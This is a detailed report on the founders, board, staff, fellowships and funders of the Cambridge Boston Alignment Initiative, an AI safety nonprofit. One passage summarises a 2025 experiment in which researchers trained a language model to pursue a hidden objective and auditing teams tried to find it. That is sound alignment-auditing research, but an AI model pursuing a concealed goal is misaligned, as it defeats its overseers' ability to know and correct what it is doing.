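# Leadership of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI)

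## What CBAI is and who founded it

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It runs research fellowships in AI safety and supports the AI safety student groups at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Four people announced it in late 2022. The founders, board members and managers are mostly different people, but public records often don't distinguish between them.

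AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers and users intend, and to keep doing so as they grow more capable. AI safety is a wider term that also covers misuse, accidents and AI governance, the study of the laws and institutions that might control the technology. The people around CBAI came to the field mostly because they worried about the extreme cases. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), for example, describes itself as a club for people worried about human extinction. The word "alignment" can confuse outsiders. Holdings' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a profile on a commercial data site, gives CBAI's aim as better "educational alignment", which wrongly suggests that it works on school curricula.

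CBAI emphasises teaching in some descriptions of its work and research in others. Its fundraising page, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, stresses educational programmes for undergraduates and graduate students. Its more recent job advert, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, presents it as a research organisation that produces original work and runs fellowships, the first of them in summer 2025. The legal purpose given in Charity Navigator's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc* also puts research first. The founders' announcement shows that they began with students.

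CBAI is legally a 501(c)(3) organisation, which means that it is exempt from US federal income tax as a charitable, educational or scientific body and that its donors can deduct their gifts. Holdings dates the ruling on CBAI's status to November 2023, eleven months after the founders went public. That is probably why *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, its entry in Cause IQ's directory of nonprofits, gives 2023 as the founding year. US nonprofits report their income, spending, officers and officers' pay each year on Form 990, which may be the best official record of who is legally in charge of a small organisation.

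A student club is seldom a registered charity, so it can have trouble accepting a foundation's grant. Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives and administers the money for the club. CBAI's profile on the funding platform Manifund, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, lists fiscal sponsorship and administrative help among CBAI's services to the Harvard and MIT groups. MAIA goes further and calls CBAI its "parent organization", although CBAI is younger than both groups.

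### The student groups came first

Alexander "Xander" Davies founded the Harvard group in spring 2022 as a computer science undergraduate. It was then called the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and is now the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). According to Nyandoro's March 2023 Harvard Crimson article, *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*, Davies had started doing machine learning research and had come across arguments that increasingly powerful AI systems might endanger humanity. He wanted the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested in the subject.

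For some months, about 15 Harvard and MIT students met once a week to read papers on alignment. Over the autumn of 2022, this reading group grew into two large organisations. The organisers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (December 2022) gives the fullest account of how that happened.

Most of their effort went into an introductory course, which they had not planned. Sam Marks, who has also served on CBAI's board, organised it using a curriculum by Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly reading groups. Participants did the reading during the two-hour meetings, with food, so that it was fresh in their minds when discussion began. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on AI safety, and most were doctoral students. The organisers presented the subject as an interesting technical problem first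 and a moral cause second, and recruited through advanced computer science and mathematics classes and through friends.

Alongside the course, in three months they opened an office for the Harvard group, paired 20 students with research mentors, and ran two small courses on AI governance, in which they retained 14 of the 15 participants. Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, two of CBAI's eventual founders, organised two retreats with 85 attendees in total, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy (the grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in 2025). The organisers thought the retreats were unusually effective because several participants at each left more inclined towards a career in the field, but they didn't report what those participants went on to do.

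In the same update, the organisers also reported failures. About 60 of the 130 people in the introductory course were still attending at the time of writing, and the dropout rate was much higher at MIT. The organisers were unsure why, but suggested a later start, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends taking part together, and perhaps a local distaste for reading groups. They also thought they had focused too much on beginners. MAIA held no advanced meetings for its committed members until late in the term, and the research programme started only in late October, so most of its students did little research. They thought the introductory course was in the wrong order, too. Many participants most liked the recent work on interpretability (the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network), but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had dropped out.

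Nyandoro reported that by March 2023 AISST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, plus a fellowship of roughly 50 other students. The 50 isn't comparable to the autumn figure of 130, which covers both groups' introductory course. Davies was still director, and Max Nadeau, another Harvard undergraduate, was his deputy.

### The announcement of December 2022

Jeyapragasan announced the founding of CBAI on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 December 2022, according to the list of posts by his account, kuhanj. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good.) The post names the founders only as "Kuhan, Trevor, Xander and Alexandra", without surnames or titles. It gives their aim as increasing the number of talented researchers working on risks from AI.

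CBAI's founders argued that reducing the risks from advanced AI is among the most important problems, and that undergraduates and graduate students "can quickly start doing valuable work" on it. They considered Boston and Cambridge an especially good place to gather such students, but said the area's AI safety community had grown faster than its facilities. They wanted to improve office space, advanced programmes, research, community events, internships and jobs. The first two needs had also come up in the student groups' update, which said that MAIA had no office and that both groups had neglected students who already knew the basics. CBAI's first project of its own was a winter machine learning bootcamp, which used a curriculum from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. CBAI ran it in partnership with the two student groups, for students who cared about AI safety but had little experience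 programming machine learning systems.

The announcement offers no evidence on how soon students can do valuable work, and the autumn's experience pointed to a more modest claim. In a reply beneath the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, one organiser guessed that six to ten student projects were under way and that almost none of the participants had done research before. The organiser thought most of the value lay in the skills they picked up. Some mentors' projects were useful in themselves, but when pitching others the organiser had warned students that the results would probably not help with alignment. CBAI had stronger evidence three years later, when its advert for a research manager mentioned papers that its first summer fellows had placed at leading machine learning conferences. However, these were an employer's pick of its best results, and the fellows had far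 more support than a student who meets a mentor for an hour a week.

The announcement also advertised jobs for full-time generalists in Boston, who might become operations associate, operations director, technical director or, "depending on personal fit", co-director. CBAI was therefore open to giving a top post to someone other than its four founders from the day it went public. The founders asked for applications by 14 December and promised replies by the end of the year.

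### The four founders

Davies is the only person on record as a founder of both AISST and CBAI. The evidence that he co-founded CBAI is the first name in the announcement and the forum account Xander123, which posted both the announcement and the student groups' update. His professional biographies credit him only with founding the Harvard group. After Harvard he joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. He set up and led its team that tests the safeguards of leading AI systems by attacking them, according to his Oxford research group's biography, OATML's *Xander Davies*. He began a doctorate at Oxford in 2024. MATS's *Xander Davies*, a biography from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him as a member of the institute's technical staff and head of its red-teaming group. He still led the red team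 in May 2026, when The Star quoted him in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Levin earned a degree in social studies at Harvard, worked for a nonprofit housing developer, returned to Harvard for a joint degree in law and public policy, and spent a summer as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Trevor Levin*, gives these details and lists him as a co-founder of CBAI. His forum profile, tlevin, adds that he was co-president of Harvard's effective altruism group and directed the governance programmes at AISST and MAIA. In June 2023, six months after the announcement, he left to join Coefficient Giving, CBAI's main known funder.

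Jeyapragasan was the experienced organiser of the four, having gained his experience in California. He studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford from 2015 to 2020, starting out as a pre-medical student. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, he recalled finding its site after his first year by searching the web for "most impactful careers". He went to a few meetings of Stanford Effective Altruism, felt out of his depth and stayed away for about three years. He returned after a 2019 retreat for organisers, which he could attend only because another member could not go. That September he began running the group on a grant for 20 hours a week, though he estimates he worked closer to 40.

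Jeyapragasan describes what followed in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021). Until 2019 the Stanford group had one real organiser and a poorly attended weekly discussion; within a year it was among the largest effective altruism groups in the world. He and his colleagues then started the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which works on threats to humanity's survival, with faculty directors and support from Open Philanthropy. SERI ran an online conference for more than a thousand people and a summer research internship for about 70. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* also credits Jeyapragasan and other members with incubating MATS, the training programme that now publishes Davies's biography. CBAI looks much like the Stanford work, moved east and narrowed to AI. Both appear to start with students and then move to mentored research, with a funded organisation supporting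 the volunteers.

He had firm views on university groups, though they changed somewhat. He was most persuaded by the argument that people can multiply their impact, since a career lasts roughly 80,000 hours and it takes far fewer to persuade another student to do more useful work. Students are also still deciding what to do with their lives. So in 2021 he told organisers to advertise aggressively, to prefer deep involvement to large audiences, to plan for who would succeed them, and to use the number of highly engaged members with careers built around doing good as a working measure of success.

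That last piece of advice was open to criticism. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Jeyapragasan about a complaint then circulating in the movement, that groups with such a measure start to treat newcomers as people to convert. Jeyapragasan agreed with much of it. He said that people can sense a sales pitch and the thoughtful ones leave. Organisers, he said, should admit what they do not know, and should care more about members reasoning well about how to do good than about members choosing a particular cause. He still saw a place for persuasion, because he thought the truth of an argument is only part of what changes minds. He also said that people can do useful work on these problems without accepting the whole philosophy, which is close to how AISST approached recruitment. In June 2023 he favoured AI safety groups over effective altruism groups, saying that universities with both had seen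 more engagement and more relevant expertise in the AI safety groups.

By then he was writing about careers in US technology policy. His kuhanj profile now lists his work as strengthening democracy and building the effective altruism community. An undated Stanford EA page lists him at Civitech.

The announcement gives only Alexandra's first name, and the biographies of the other three do not mention her, so her earlier and later work cannot be compared with theirs.

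Several people who built the student groups do not appear among CBAI's founders, including Marks, Nadeau and Kaivalya Hariharan, an MIT student of computer science and mathematics. Zero G Talent's *Kaivalya Hariharan* names him as the founder of MAIA. The source is weak, since Zero G Talent is a recruitment site that takes its data from the start-up investor Y Combinator, but nothing in the 2022 posts contradicts it. Levin and Jeyapragasan are easy to take for founders of MAIA as well, because they organised for both groups that autumn.

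## The board and the staff directors

Two of CBAI's founders, Jeyapragasan and Levin, still held legal posts there in 2024, but each worked only about an hour a week. Other people ran its offices and programmes. This arrangement is ordinary for a small American nonprofit, but it is hard to see from the titles because a "director" may be a board member or an employee who manages one part of the work.

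A nonprofit has no owners, and its board of directors is legally responsible for it. The board usually appoints the most senior employee, sets that person's pay, approves the annual budget and votes on changes to the founding documents. Board members exercise these powers together, so one member normally can't hire anyone or sign a lease without the board's agreement. They have a legal duty to stay informed and to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own when they vote. Most have jobs elsewhere and serve unpaid.

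Officers hold the named legal posts. A president typically chairs meetings or signs on the organisation's behalf, a secretary keeps the minutes and a treasurer oversees the finances. An officer may be a board member, a staff member or both. Staff directors have whatever authority the board delegates to them, usually through an executive director who runs the organisation day to day. These directors can decide which applicants to admit, whom to hire for junior posts and which caterer to use, within a budget the board has approved.

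CBAI probably rewrote its charter between its tax returns for 2023 and 2024, a change that would normally need a board vote. For 2023, Lucido, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax data, lists CBAI's mission as "charitable and educational activities". For 2024, Grantable, a similar site for people seeking grants, quotes a purpose from an "amended and restated certificate of incorporation", which adds scientific work and makes research the primary activity. The second return may only describe an older text more fully, but if CBAI did rewrite its charter, the board endorsed the move from teaching towards research.

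### The officers in 2024

CBAI reported five officers and board members for 2024, according to Grantable:

| Name | Title | Hours a week | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhan Jeyapragasan | President | 1 | None listed |
| Trevor Levin | Secretary | 1 | None listed |
| Sam Marks | Board member | 1 | None listed |
| Annie Barnett | Treasurer until June | 40 | $38,440 |
| Carson Ezell | Treasurer from June | 5 | $8,143 |

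Barnett was the only one of the five working full time. If the $38,440 covers roughly half a year, it comes to about $77,000 a year. That is an ordinary staff salary at CBAI. Two years later, its job advert *Fellowship Operations Associate* offered $70,000 to $90,000. Barnett was therefore probably an employee who also served as treasurer. Ezell took over the title in June but, at five hours a week, can't have taken over all of Barnett's work.

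From June onwards, the remaining four officers and board members worked a combined eight hours a week, in a year when CBAI spent about $1.1 million. Other employees or contractors must have done nearly all the daily work. They aren't named on Form 990 because it lists ordinary staff only if they are highly paid.

The one-hour figures are probably rough, since nonprofits estimate these hours themselves and often report a token number for people who only attend meetings. An hour a week would be about 50 hours a year, which is enough time for a board member to read the accounts, meet colleagues every month or two and help with an occasional crisis, but not to run a fellowship.

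Only Marks has the title "board member". The form has separate boxes for directors and officers, but Grantable reproduces the titles without the boxes, so Jeyapragasan, Barnett and Ezell may have had votes on the board or only held office. Levin was on the board by April 2026, when CBAI's website listed him as a member.

Grantable labels the return a Form 990-PF, the version for private foundations, which typically get their money from one donor and give grants. This is probably a mistake, because the fields that only a foundation would fill in, such as net investment income, are blank, and Lucido attributes the 2023 pay data to an ordinary Form 990. Copies like these can be unreliable. The two profiles agree on CBAI's income and assets for 2023, but one lists expenses of $1.13 million and the other lists zero.

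The latest tax return in Grantable's profile of CBAI, last updated in April 2026, is for 2024. The 2025 return, which would list that year's officers, was probably not due yet, because nonprofits that use the calendar year have until mid-May to file, or mid-November with an extension.

### The staff in 2026

In April 2026, CBAI's website listed Emre Yavuz as Director of Programs and Maite Abadia-Manthei as Director of Operations. Three research managers and an operations associate worked under them. The website listed no executive director. The board included Levin and Marks, but this doesn't show that anyone else had left it since 2024.

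CBAI's job adverts from that year give a better idea of how the two staff directors divide the work. *Program Lead, AIxBio* advertises a job starting in May 2026. The successful candidate would set the strategy of a new fellowship on AI and biosecurity, manage its research managers and report to the Director of Programs, so the Director of Programs oversees at least two layers of staff.

The Director of Operations is responsible for the books and budgets. The fellowship operations associate, whom CBAI also wanted to start in May, would coordinate with that director on bookkeeping and spending but report to the Director of Programs. The associate's job is mostly booking venues, ordering meals and arranging travel, so CBAI appears to group its staff more by the programme they serve than by the kind of work they do.

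Two later CBAI adverts, *Sites Manager* and *Operations Associate*, are for posts under the Director of Operations. The sites manager, starting in September 2026, would look after three offices in Harvard Square, track spending against the budget and send regular summaries to "CBAI leadership". The operations associate's job, from August 2026, is split between CBAI and MAIA, and the associate answers to both the Director of Operations and MAIA's director. All four adverts mention the senior posts without naming who holds them, so they don't confirm that Yavuz and Abadia-Manthei were still in theirs that summer.

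None of the four adverts mentions an executive director. This is only weak evidence that CBAI doesn't have one, because there is little reason to describe the top of the organisation in an advert for an office manager. In the biosecurity advert, CBAI tells applicants that they will work with the Director of Programs "and organizational leadership", which suggests that someone besides the Director of Programs counts as leadership. That could be the Director of Operations, members of the board, or an executive director whom the website left out.

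The simplest explanation is that Yavuz and Abadia-Manthei ran CBAI jointly in the spring of 2026 and answered to the board. The founders had said in 2022 that a new recruit might become co-director. Alternatively, the top job may have been vacant for a few months while the board looked for someone.

If there was no executive director, the board had more to do. It normally supervises one person, who settles disagreements between departments. Without that person, board members have to judge each staff director's work separately and settle disagreements themselves, such as when one director wants more fellows and the other wants to save the money. They would struggle to do this well in an hour a week. They could ask one member to act as a go-between, and the president would be an obvious choice.

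### Is Jeyapragasan the executive director?

A machine-compiled wiki lists Jeyapragasan as CBAI's executive director "to present". Its source is kuhanj's *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2022), which gives none of the four founders a title. Jeyapragasan posted the announcement himself, so it is good evidence that he co-founded CBAI, but it can't show what job he held in later years. The wiki's compiler software may have written "to present" only because it found no end date.

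The 2024 tax return is better evidence, because someone at the organisation has to sign it under penalty of perjury. It lists Jeyapragasan as president, working one hour a week without pay. The form's instructions require a nonprofit to list whoever has ultimate responsibility for running it, whatever their title. If CBAI had an executive director in 2024, that person should be on the return, but none of the five people listed has that title. CBAI may have treated Jeyapragasan as its top manager on the form, or it may have had no executive director that year. In either case, he was not running CBAI from day to day unless the reported hours are badly wrong.

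He may have done so earlier. Somebody had to manage CBAI in its first months, and he had more experience of this than the other founders whose careers are known. The 2023 return might settle the question, but Lucido leaves out the names. It shows five officers, three of them unpaid, and one board member who was paid about $19,000. That is far below a full-time annual salary at the rates CBAI later advertised. It could be pay for part of a year, either to Jeyapragasan or to someone else.

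Since then his main work has been elsewhere. A later biography describes him as working at Movement Labs on cost-effective ways to safeguard democracy, and refers to the founding of CBAI as past work. His kuhanj profile lists ten entries after the founding announcement, the latest from November 2025, and none has CBAI in its title. The biography and the profile can't show that he gave up the presidency, because an unpaid presidency would fit easily around another job and people can lead an organisation without writing about it.

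The strongest evidence against the wiki is CBAI's own staff list of April 2026, because an organisation would rarely leave its chief executive off its website. The safest description of Jeyapragasan is therefore co-founder, and president in 2024. A newer return would be the best place to check whether he was still president in 2026. The presidency may matter more than its hours suggest. If he also had a vote on the board, he had a say in who ran CBAI and how much it could spend, which few of its full-time employees would have.

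### Marks and Anthropic

Marks, who organised the student groups' introductory course in 2022, is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He works on ways to find out whether an AI system has goals that its makers didn't intend. In a 2025 experiment, he and his colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, and the one that failed could question the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data.

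A board member with this background can judge whether a proposed research programme is good, which an accountant or a lawyer usually can't. He also has inside knowledge of the student groups. He took no pay from CBAI in 2024, so he could criticise its staff without risking his income.

His job also creates a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic recruits from the small pool of young safety researchers that CBAI trains, and some of them may want to test Anthropic's models or criticise its policies. If the board voted on a partnership with Anthropic, or on backing a project that might embarrass the company, Marks would owe a duty to CBAI while being paid by Anthropic. Board members usually handle such conflicts by declaring the interest and not voting, and nonprofits report on Form 990 whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy.

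There is no sign that Marks has used his seat to favour his employer. When CBAI advertised where its first summer fellows had gone, it named Goodfire and Redwood Research but not Anthropic, although an advert is unlikely to be a full list. CBAI's staff recruit its mentors, so a board member would have few chances to steer individual fellows towards one company. He could have more influence over broad decisions, such as which kinds of research CBAI funds. He would need colleagues without similar ties to check his judgement on those decisions, and Levin, a fellow board member, works for CBAI's main funder.

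## The fellowships and student groups, and who runs them

CBAI's main programme is now a full-time research fellowship that lasts about two months. CBAI's staff decide which applicants reach a mentor, and they provide housing, an office and a stipend. The mentor and the fellow decide what to study. Students lead the student groups AISST and MAIA, while CBAI handles much of the groups' money and administration.

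CBAI and the student groups both use the word "fellowship." *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* describes AISST's fellowship as a reading group that meets for two hours a week over eight weeks, with a free meal. A person who "runs an AI safety fellowship in Harvard Square" could therefore be a CBAI employee or a Harvard student.

### How a CBAI fellowship works

Mentors influence the intake before anyone applies. In its call for the spring 2026 fellowship, CBAI sent applicants to a web page listing the projects each mentor wanted to pursue and the qualifications they were looking for.

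Ogar (2026), in *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*, describes the application process for the following summer. Applicants filled in a general form and had a 15-minute interview with CBAI. Some then answered a question or did a test task for a particular mentor, and those applying for technical projects also had their coding checked. Finally, the mentor interviewed them. In the spring, CBAI had listed the mentor's task before its own interview. Putting the CBAI interview first saves mentors from marking the work of people CBAI would turn down anyway, which matters more with twice as many places.

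CBAI's research managers help review applications and interview candidates. The calls don't specify who makes the final decision, but mentors probably have a veto, since CBAI would have little reason to give them a fellow they had interviewed and didn't want. Mentors can only choose among the candidates CBAI lets through. CBAI can't sponsor visas, so foreign applicants must already have permission to work in the United States.

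Mentors give each fellow one or two hours a week, or 9 to 18 hours over a nine-week summer. Research managers provide much of the other support. According to CBAI's advert for the post, 70% of the job is work on the fellows' projects. The manager meets fellows one to one, helps them find literature, works through problems with their experiments and data, and agrees objectives with their mentors. The other 30% covers reading groups, workshops, speakers and a weekly briefing on developments in the field.

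Research managers don't choose the direction of the research. CBAI tells applicants for the job that "mentors and fellows own that", and that a manager may become a co-author only after contributing substantially and if the mentor and fellow agree. In spring 2026 CBAI had one research manager for technical work and one for governance. If they worked 40-hour weeks and all 15 places were full, each fellow would have had nearly four hours of a manager's time a week, compared with one or two hours from a mentor, who has more say over the project.

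This arrangement gives fellows some protection from CBAI's own interests. A board member or funder who disliked a project would have no obvious way to stop it once it had started, except by pressuring the mentor or cutting off the money. CBAI still has a lot of influence before projects start, because it recruits the mentors and chooses the fellowship's subjects. In summer 2026 the subjects were technical safety, AI governance, technical governance (such as tracking computing power and testing models) and the economics of advanced AI.

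Fellows are meant to finish with a paper, a blog post or a demonstration. Each can use up to $10,000 worth of computing, and CBAI offers to help them present their work at conferences. Fellows can also apply for an extension. CBAI pays for extensions, so it presumably decides who gets them.

### Three cohorts

| Cohort | Dates | Places | Stipend | Stipend per week | Longest extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
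| Summer 2025 | Two months | Up to 15 | $8,000 | About $920 | 4 months |
| Spring 2026 | 2 February to 10 April | Up to 15 | $8,000 | $800 | 4 months |
| Summer 2026 | 8 June to 10 August | 30 planned | $10,000 | About $1,110 | 6 months |

The extension given for summer 2025 is the longest any of its fellows had received by the spring call. The figure of 30 places comes from an events listing, AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), and fits CBAI's stated plan to double the cohort. The weekly stipend rose by almost 40% between spring and summer 2026. CBAI also offered housing both times, a large benefit in Cambridge. In 2025 fellows could get up to $2,500 a month towards rent instead.

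All these figures are for places, and CBAI doesn't say how many fellows took part in any of its calls. Some cohorts may have been smaller than planned, since people turn down offers and mentors may not find anyone suitable.

It is also unclear whether CBAI ran a cohort in autumn 2026. Its hiring adverts that year mentioned plans for autumn, spring and summer cycles, but those plans could easily have slipped. The presence of fellows in the office that autumn wouldn't prove there was a new cohort, because a summer fellow with a six-month extension could have stayed until February 2027.

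The call for the first cohort names "emre" at CBAI as the contact for questions. This is presumably Emre Yavuz, whom CBAI listed as Director of Programs in April 2026, so he was probably involved in running the fellowship from the start, although the call doesn't give his title at the time.

The same call lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and several universities among the mentors' institutions. Marks, a member of CBAI's board, works at Anthropic. By summer 2026, the mentors' institutions that CBAI named were mainly Boston-area universities and policy organisations such as RAND and the Institute for Progress. Both lists are incomplete, so Anthropic's researchers may still have been mentoring.

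### What the first fellows achieved

CBAI says that fellows in its summer 2025 cohort published a spotlight paper (one the organisers chose to highlight) at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had papers accepted at ICLR, another leading conference. CBAI also says that some fellows joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, or Redwood Research, while others set up their own research group or presented reports to policymakers in Washington.

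These would be good results for a first cohort, but CBAI describes them inconsistently. In the spring 2026 call, it said that fellows had been "accepted into NeurIPS", which sounds like the main conference. The job adverts specify that the spotlight paper was at a workshop, where acceptance is usually easier. CBAI also said in the call that fellows had joined Goodfire and Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, whereas the later adverts name Goodfire and Redwood. Redwood has worked out of Constellation's offices, so both versions could refer to the same person, or somebody may have changed jobs.

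CBAI doesn't give the papers' titles in its calls or adverts, so an outsider can't look up the authors, see how many were fellows, or check whether the work began before the fellowship. A doctoral student who arrives with a half-finished paper may publish it soon afterwards whatever CBAI does.

The number of fellows also matters. "Some of our fellows" at two organisations means at least two people, and two people would be about 13% of 15 fellows or 25% of eight. These percentages would only be useful if CBAI had followed up with every fellow, including those who left the field or went back to their degrees.

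About half of the first cohort received funding to continue for one to four months, the only outcome for which CBAI gives a proportion. This suggests that many fellows wanted to carry on and that CBAI thought their projects deserved funding. But CBAI was judging its own programme, and the figure would also rise if it had more money for extensions.

Even a complete list of outcomes wouldn't show how much the fellowship helped, because CBAI selects people who already look promising, and some of them would have published papers or found safety jobs anyway. The best comparison might be with applicants who reached the mentor interview and narrowly missed a place. CBAI could check a year later how many of them had published or were working in the field. If they had done nearly as well as the fellows, the programme would mostly be selecting talented people rather than developing their skills. With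 cohorts of 15, it would take several years of results to distinguish a real difference between the groups from luck.

CBAI seems to have known it needed better evidence. In 2026 it advertised for a *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, whose duties would include working out how to assess fellows' progress and the programme's effectiveness from one cohort to the next.

### How CBAI planned to divide the work in 2026

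CBAI said in its 2026 adverts that it would quadruple its team, but did not give its current size. Its website listed six staff that April. The table shows how the new posts were to fit together.

| Post | Main responsibility | Reports to | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research manager, AI safety | Supporting fellows' projects | Director of Programs | $100,000 to $145,000 |
| Research program associate | Designing selection, mentor matching and evaluation | Director of Programs | $100,000 to $125,000 |
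| AIxBio program lead | Running the new biosecurity fellowship | Director of Programs | $110,000 to $130,000 |
| AIxBio research manager | Supporting biosecurity fellows' projects | AIxBio program lead | $100,000 to $115,000 |
| Workshops and events lead | Running workshops and networking events | Not stated | Not stated |

The biosecurity fellowship is for research on how AI could make biological threats worse and how to prevent that. According to *Research Manager, AIxBio*, projects might test what AI models can do with biological systems, or study rules for research that could be used for harm as well as good. The fellowship's program lead would have more independence than anyone else below the two staff directors. The lead would set strategy, manage staff and recruit mentors, but wouldn't do research.

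The research program associate would design the rules for choosing fellows, matching them with mentors and tracking their goals, but wouldn't manage fellows or handle logistics. The rule-setting overlaps with the work of the research managers, who interview applicants, and the AIxBio lead, who works on selection criteria for the biosecurity fellowship. If they disagreed, the Director of Programs, who is above all of them, would probably decide.

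That would leave the Director of Programs with a lot to do, because the fellowship operations associate also reports to them, along with the research managers, the associate and the AIxBio lead. A separate biosecurity lead takes on some of this work, but CBAI didn't advertise an equivalent post for the original AI safety fellowship, so the Director of Programs presumably continued to run that directly. The adverts show only what CBAI intended, and it may not have filled every post.

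The workshops lead would take over the kind of work Levin and Jeyapragasan did when they organised the 2022 retreats. By 2026 there were five Harvard-MIT AI Safety Workshops each academic year in Essex, Massachusetts, each with about 40 participants and 10 guests. *Workshops and Events Lead* describes CBAI's plan to increase the number of workshops to eight, which would raise the number of participant places from about 200 to 320 a year, though some students may attend more than one workshop.

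The workshops lead, a CBAI employee, was to have overall responsibility for the workshops. The lead would choose the participants together with AISST and MAIA, invite guests from AI companies and research organisations, and plan the sessions. The lead would also run monthly networking events in Cambridge and look for university research groups that wanted to hold specialist weekends. AISST calls the workshops "joint AISST and MAIA workshops" on its course page, without mentioning CBAI, and students may well think of them as their own events.

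### Who leads AISST and MAIA

Anna Krolik was MAIA's director in June 2026, according to its website. Nixon Hanna directed AISF, which probably stands for AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The other members of the executive board were Ionel Chiosa, Jurgis Kemeklis, Ionut Gabriel Stan, Felix Tudose and Ryan Baylon, who handled operations. Nine others were organisers. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, was the faculty adviser, and CBAI lists his laboratory among those its fellows can collaborate with.

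AISST's current directors are harder to identify, because it names no leaders on its course page or in *Our Mission*. Davies and Nadeau led the group in 2023, but student groups change leaders often, so we can't assume they still do. By March 2024, when Harvard Magazine (2024) covered AISST, Naomi Bashkansky was its director of technical programs and helped run an introductory reading group.

The student leaders appear to control most of what their members see. AISST runs its introductory course every semester and in the summer, with discussions led by members who have research experience. It also runs a policy course. AISST says on its web page that it has typically had more than a hundred applicants a semester and accepted about half. Parts of that page date from 2023, so the figures may be out of date. On its fundraising page, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, CBAI says only that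 it supports the groups in doing research and running fellowships.

Much of this support is practical. In *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*, Open Philanthropy recorded a grant to CBAI for the groups' operating costs. CBAI also provides administrative help, including an operations associate who works partly for MAIA. Its spring 2026 fellows shared workspace with the two groups, and AISST holds its course meetings in Harvard Square, where CBAI has its offices.

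In its early years, AISST benefited especially from having an office and an outside organisation to hold its money. Harvard hadn't officially recognised the group as of March 2024, and a philanthropic donor was paying for its office and operations. Recognised student groups can often book university rooms and keep money in university accounts, so a group without that status has more reason to rely on a charity such as CBAI.

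### "Parent organization" or fiscal sponsor?

MAIA calls CBAI its "parent organization", which suggests more control than CBAI's description of itself as a fiscal sponsor. A parent organisation normally controls the groups under it, often by appointing their leaders. A fiscal sponsor must make sure a group spends its charitable money properly, but usually lets the group's leaders run its activities.

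Both descriptions can be accurate, because fiscal sponsorship takes different forms. In one common form, the group is legally part of the charity, which employs any staff and signs any contracts, so "parent" is a fair description. In another, the group is a separate organisation that receives grants from the charity and reports on how it spent them, which makes "parent" misleading. CBAI's Manifund profile doesn't specify which form applies to either group.

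The operations associate has two bosses, one of whom is MAIA's director. This is some evidence that control of MAIA is shared, since the arrangement would be unlikely if CBAI simply managed MAIA as a department. MAIA also lists its own executive board, but does not explain how people join it or whether CBAI has a say in that.

In either version, CBAI could refuse to pay for something that broke the law or fell outside its charitable purpose. It would also have considerable informal power, since a group that depends on it for money, administration and office space has reason to listen to CBAI's staff. The student directors could look for another sponsor if they fell out with CBAI, but they would also have to persuade their funder to move the money.

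## The funders and their influence

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has provided nearly all of CBAI's known funding. Under its old name, it announced about $4 million in grants to CBAI, roughly two-thirds of it for the student groups at Harvard and MIT. The funder doesn't appear to choose CBAI's staff or fellows, but it has a lot of influence over which programmes CBAI can afford.

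| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Machine learning bootcamps and a student research programme (two grants) |
| Probably February 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including the student groups |
| Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | Office for the Harvard group |
| Between March and December 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students |
| August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for organisers of university AI groups |
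| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's running costs and office |
| Probably December 2023 | $66,950 | Organisers' workshop |
| 2023 or 2024 | $143,751 | Office for MAIA |
| By the end of 2024 | $42,807 | Cybersecurity bootcamp |
| After December 2023 | $78,000 | Organisers' workshop |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of AISST and MAIA |
| For summer 2025 | $350,000 | CBAI's research fellowship |
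| May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference on artificial general intelligence |
| **Total** | **$4,016,246** | |

The dates of the October 2024 award and the December 2023 MAIA grant come from Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. The month of the bootcamp grants comes from a copy of Open Philanthropy's grants database. Several other dates are inferred from mentions of earlier support. For example, Open Philanthropy described the $66,950 workshop grant as following its August 2023 support, which was probably the $38,220 grant for an earlier workshop. The February and March dates are less certain because they rest on similar remarks about the Harvard office and the Harvard group that could refer to other grants.

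### One funder, three payers

CBAI's tax records, as listed by Grantable, show nine gifts in 2023 and 2024 from three organisations, the largest of which is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The amounts suggest that CBAI did not have a big local backer in California in addition to Open Philanthropy, though the list of donors alone might give that impression.

| Payer | Gifts, 2023 and 2024 | Announced grants that correspond | Difference |
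|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2,399,420 | $550,000, $612,470, $1,170,000 and $66,950 | None |
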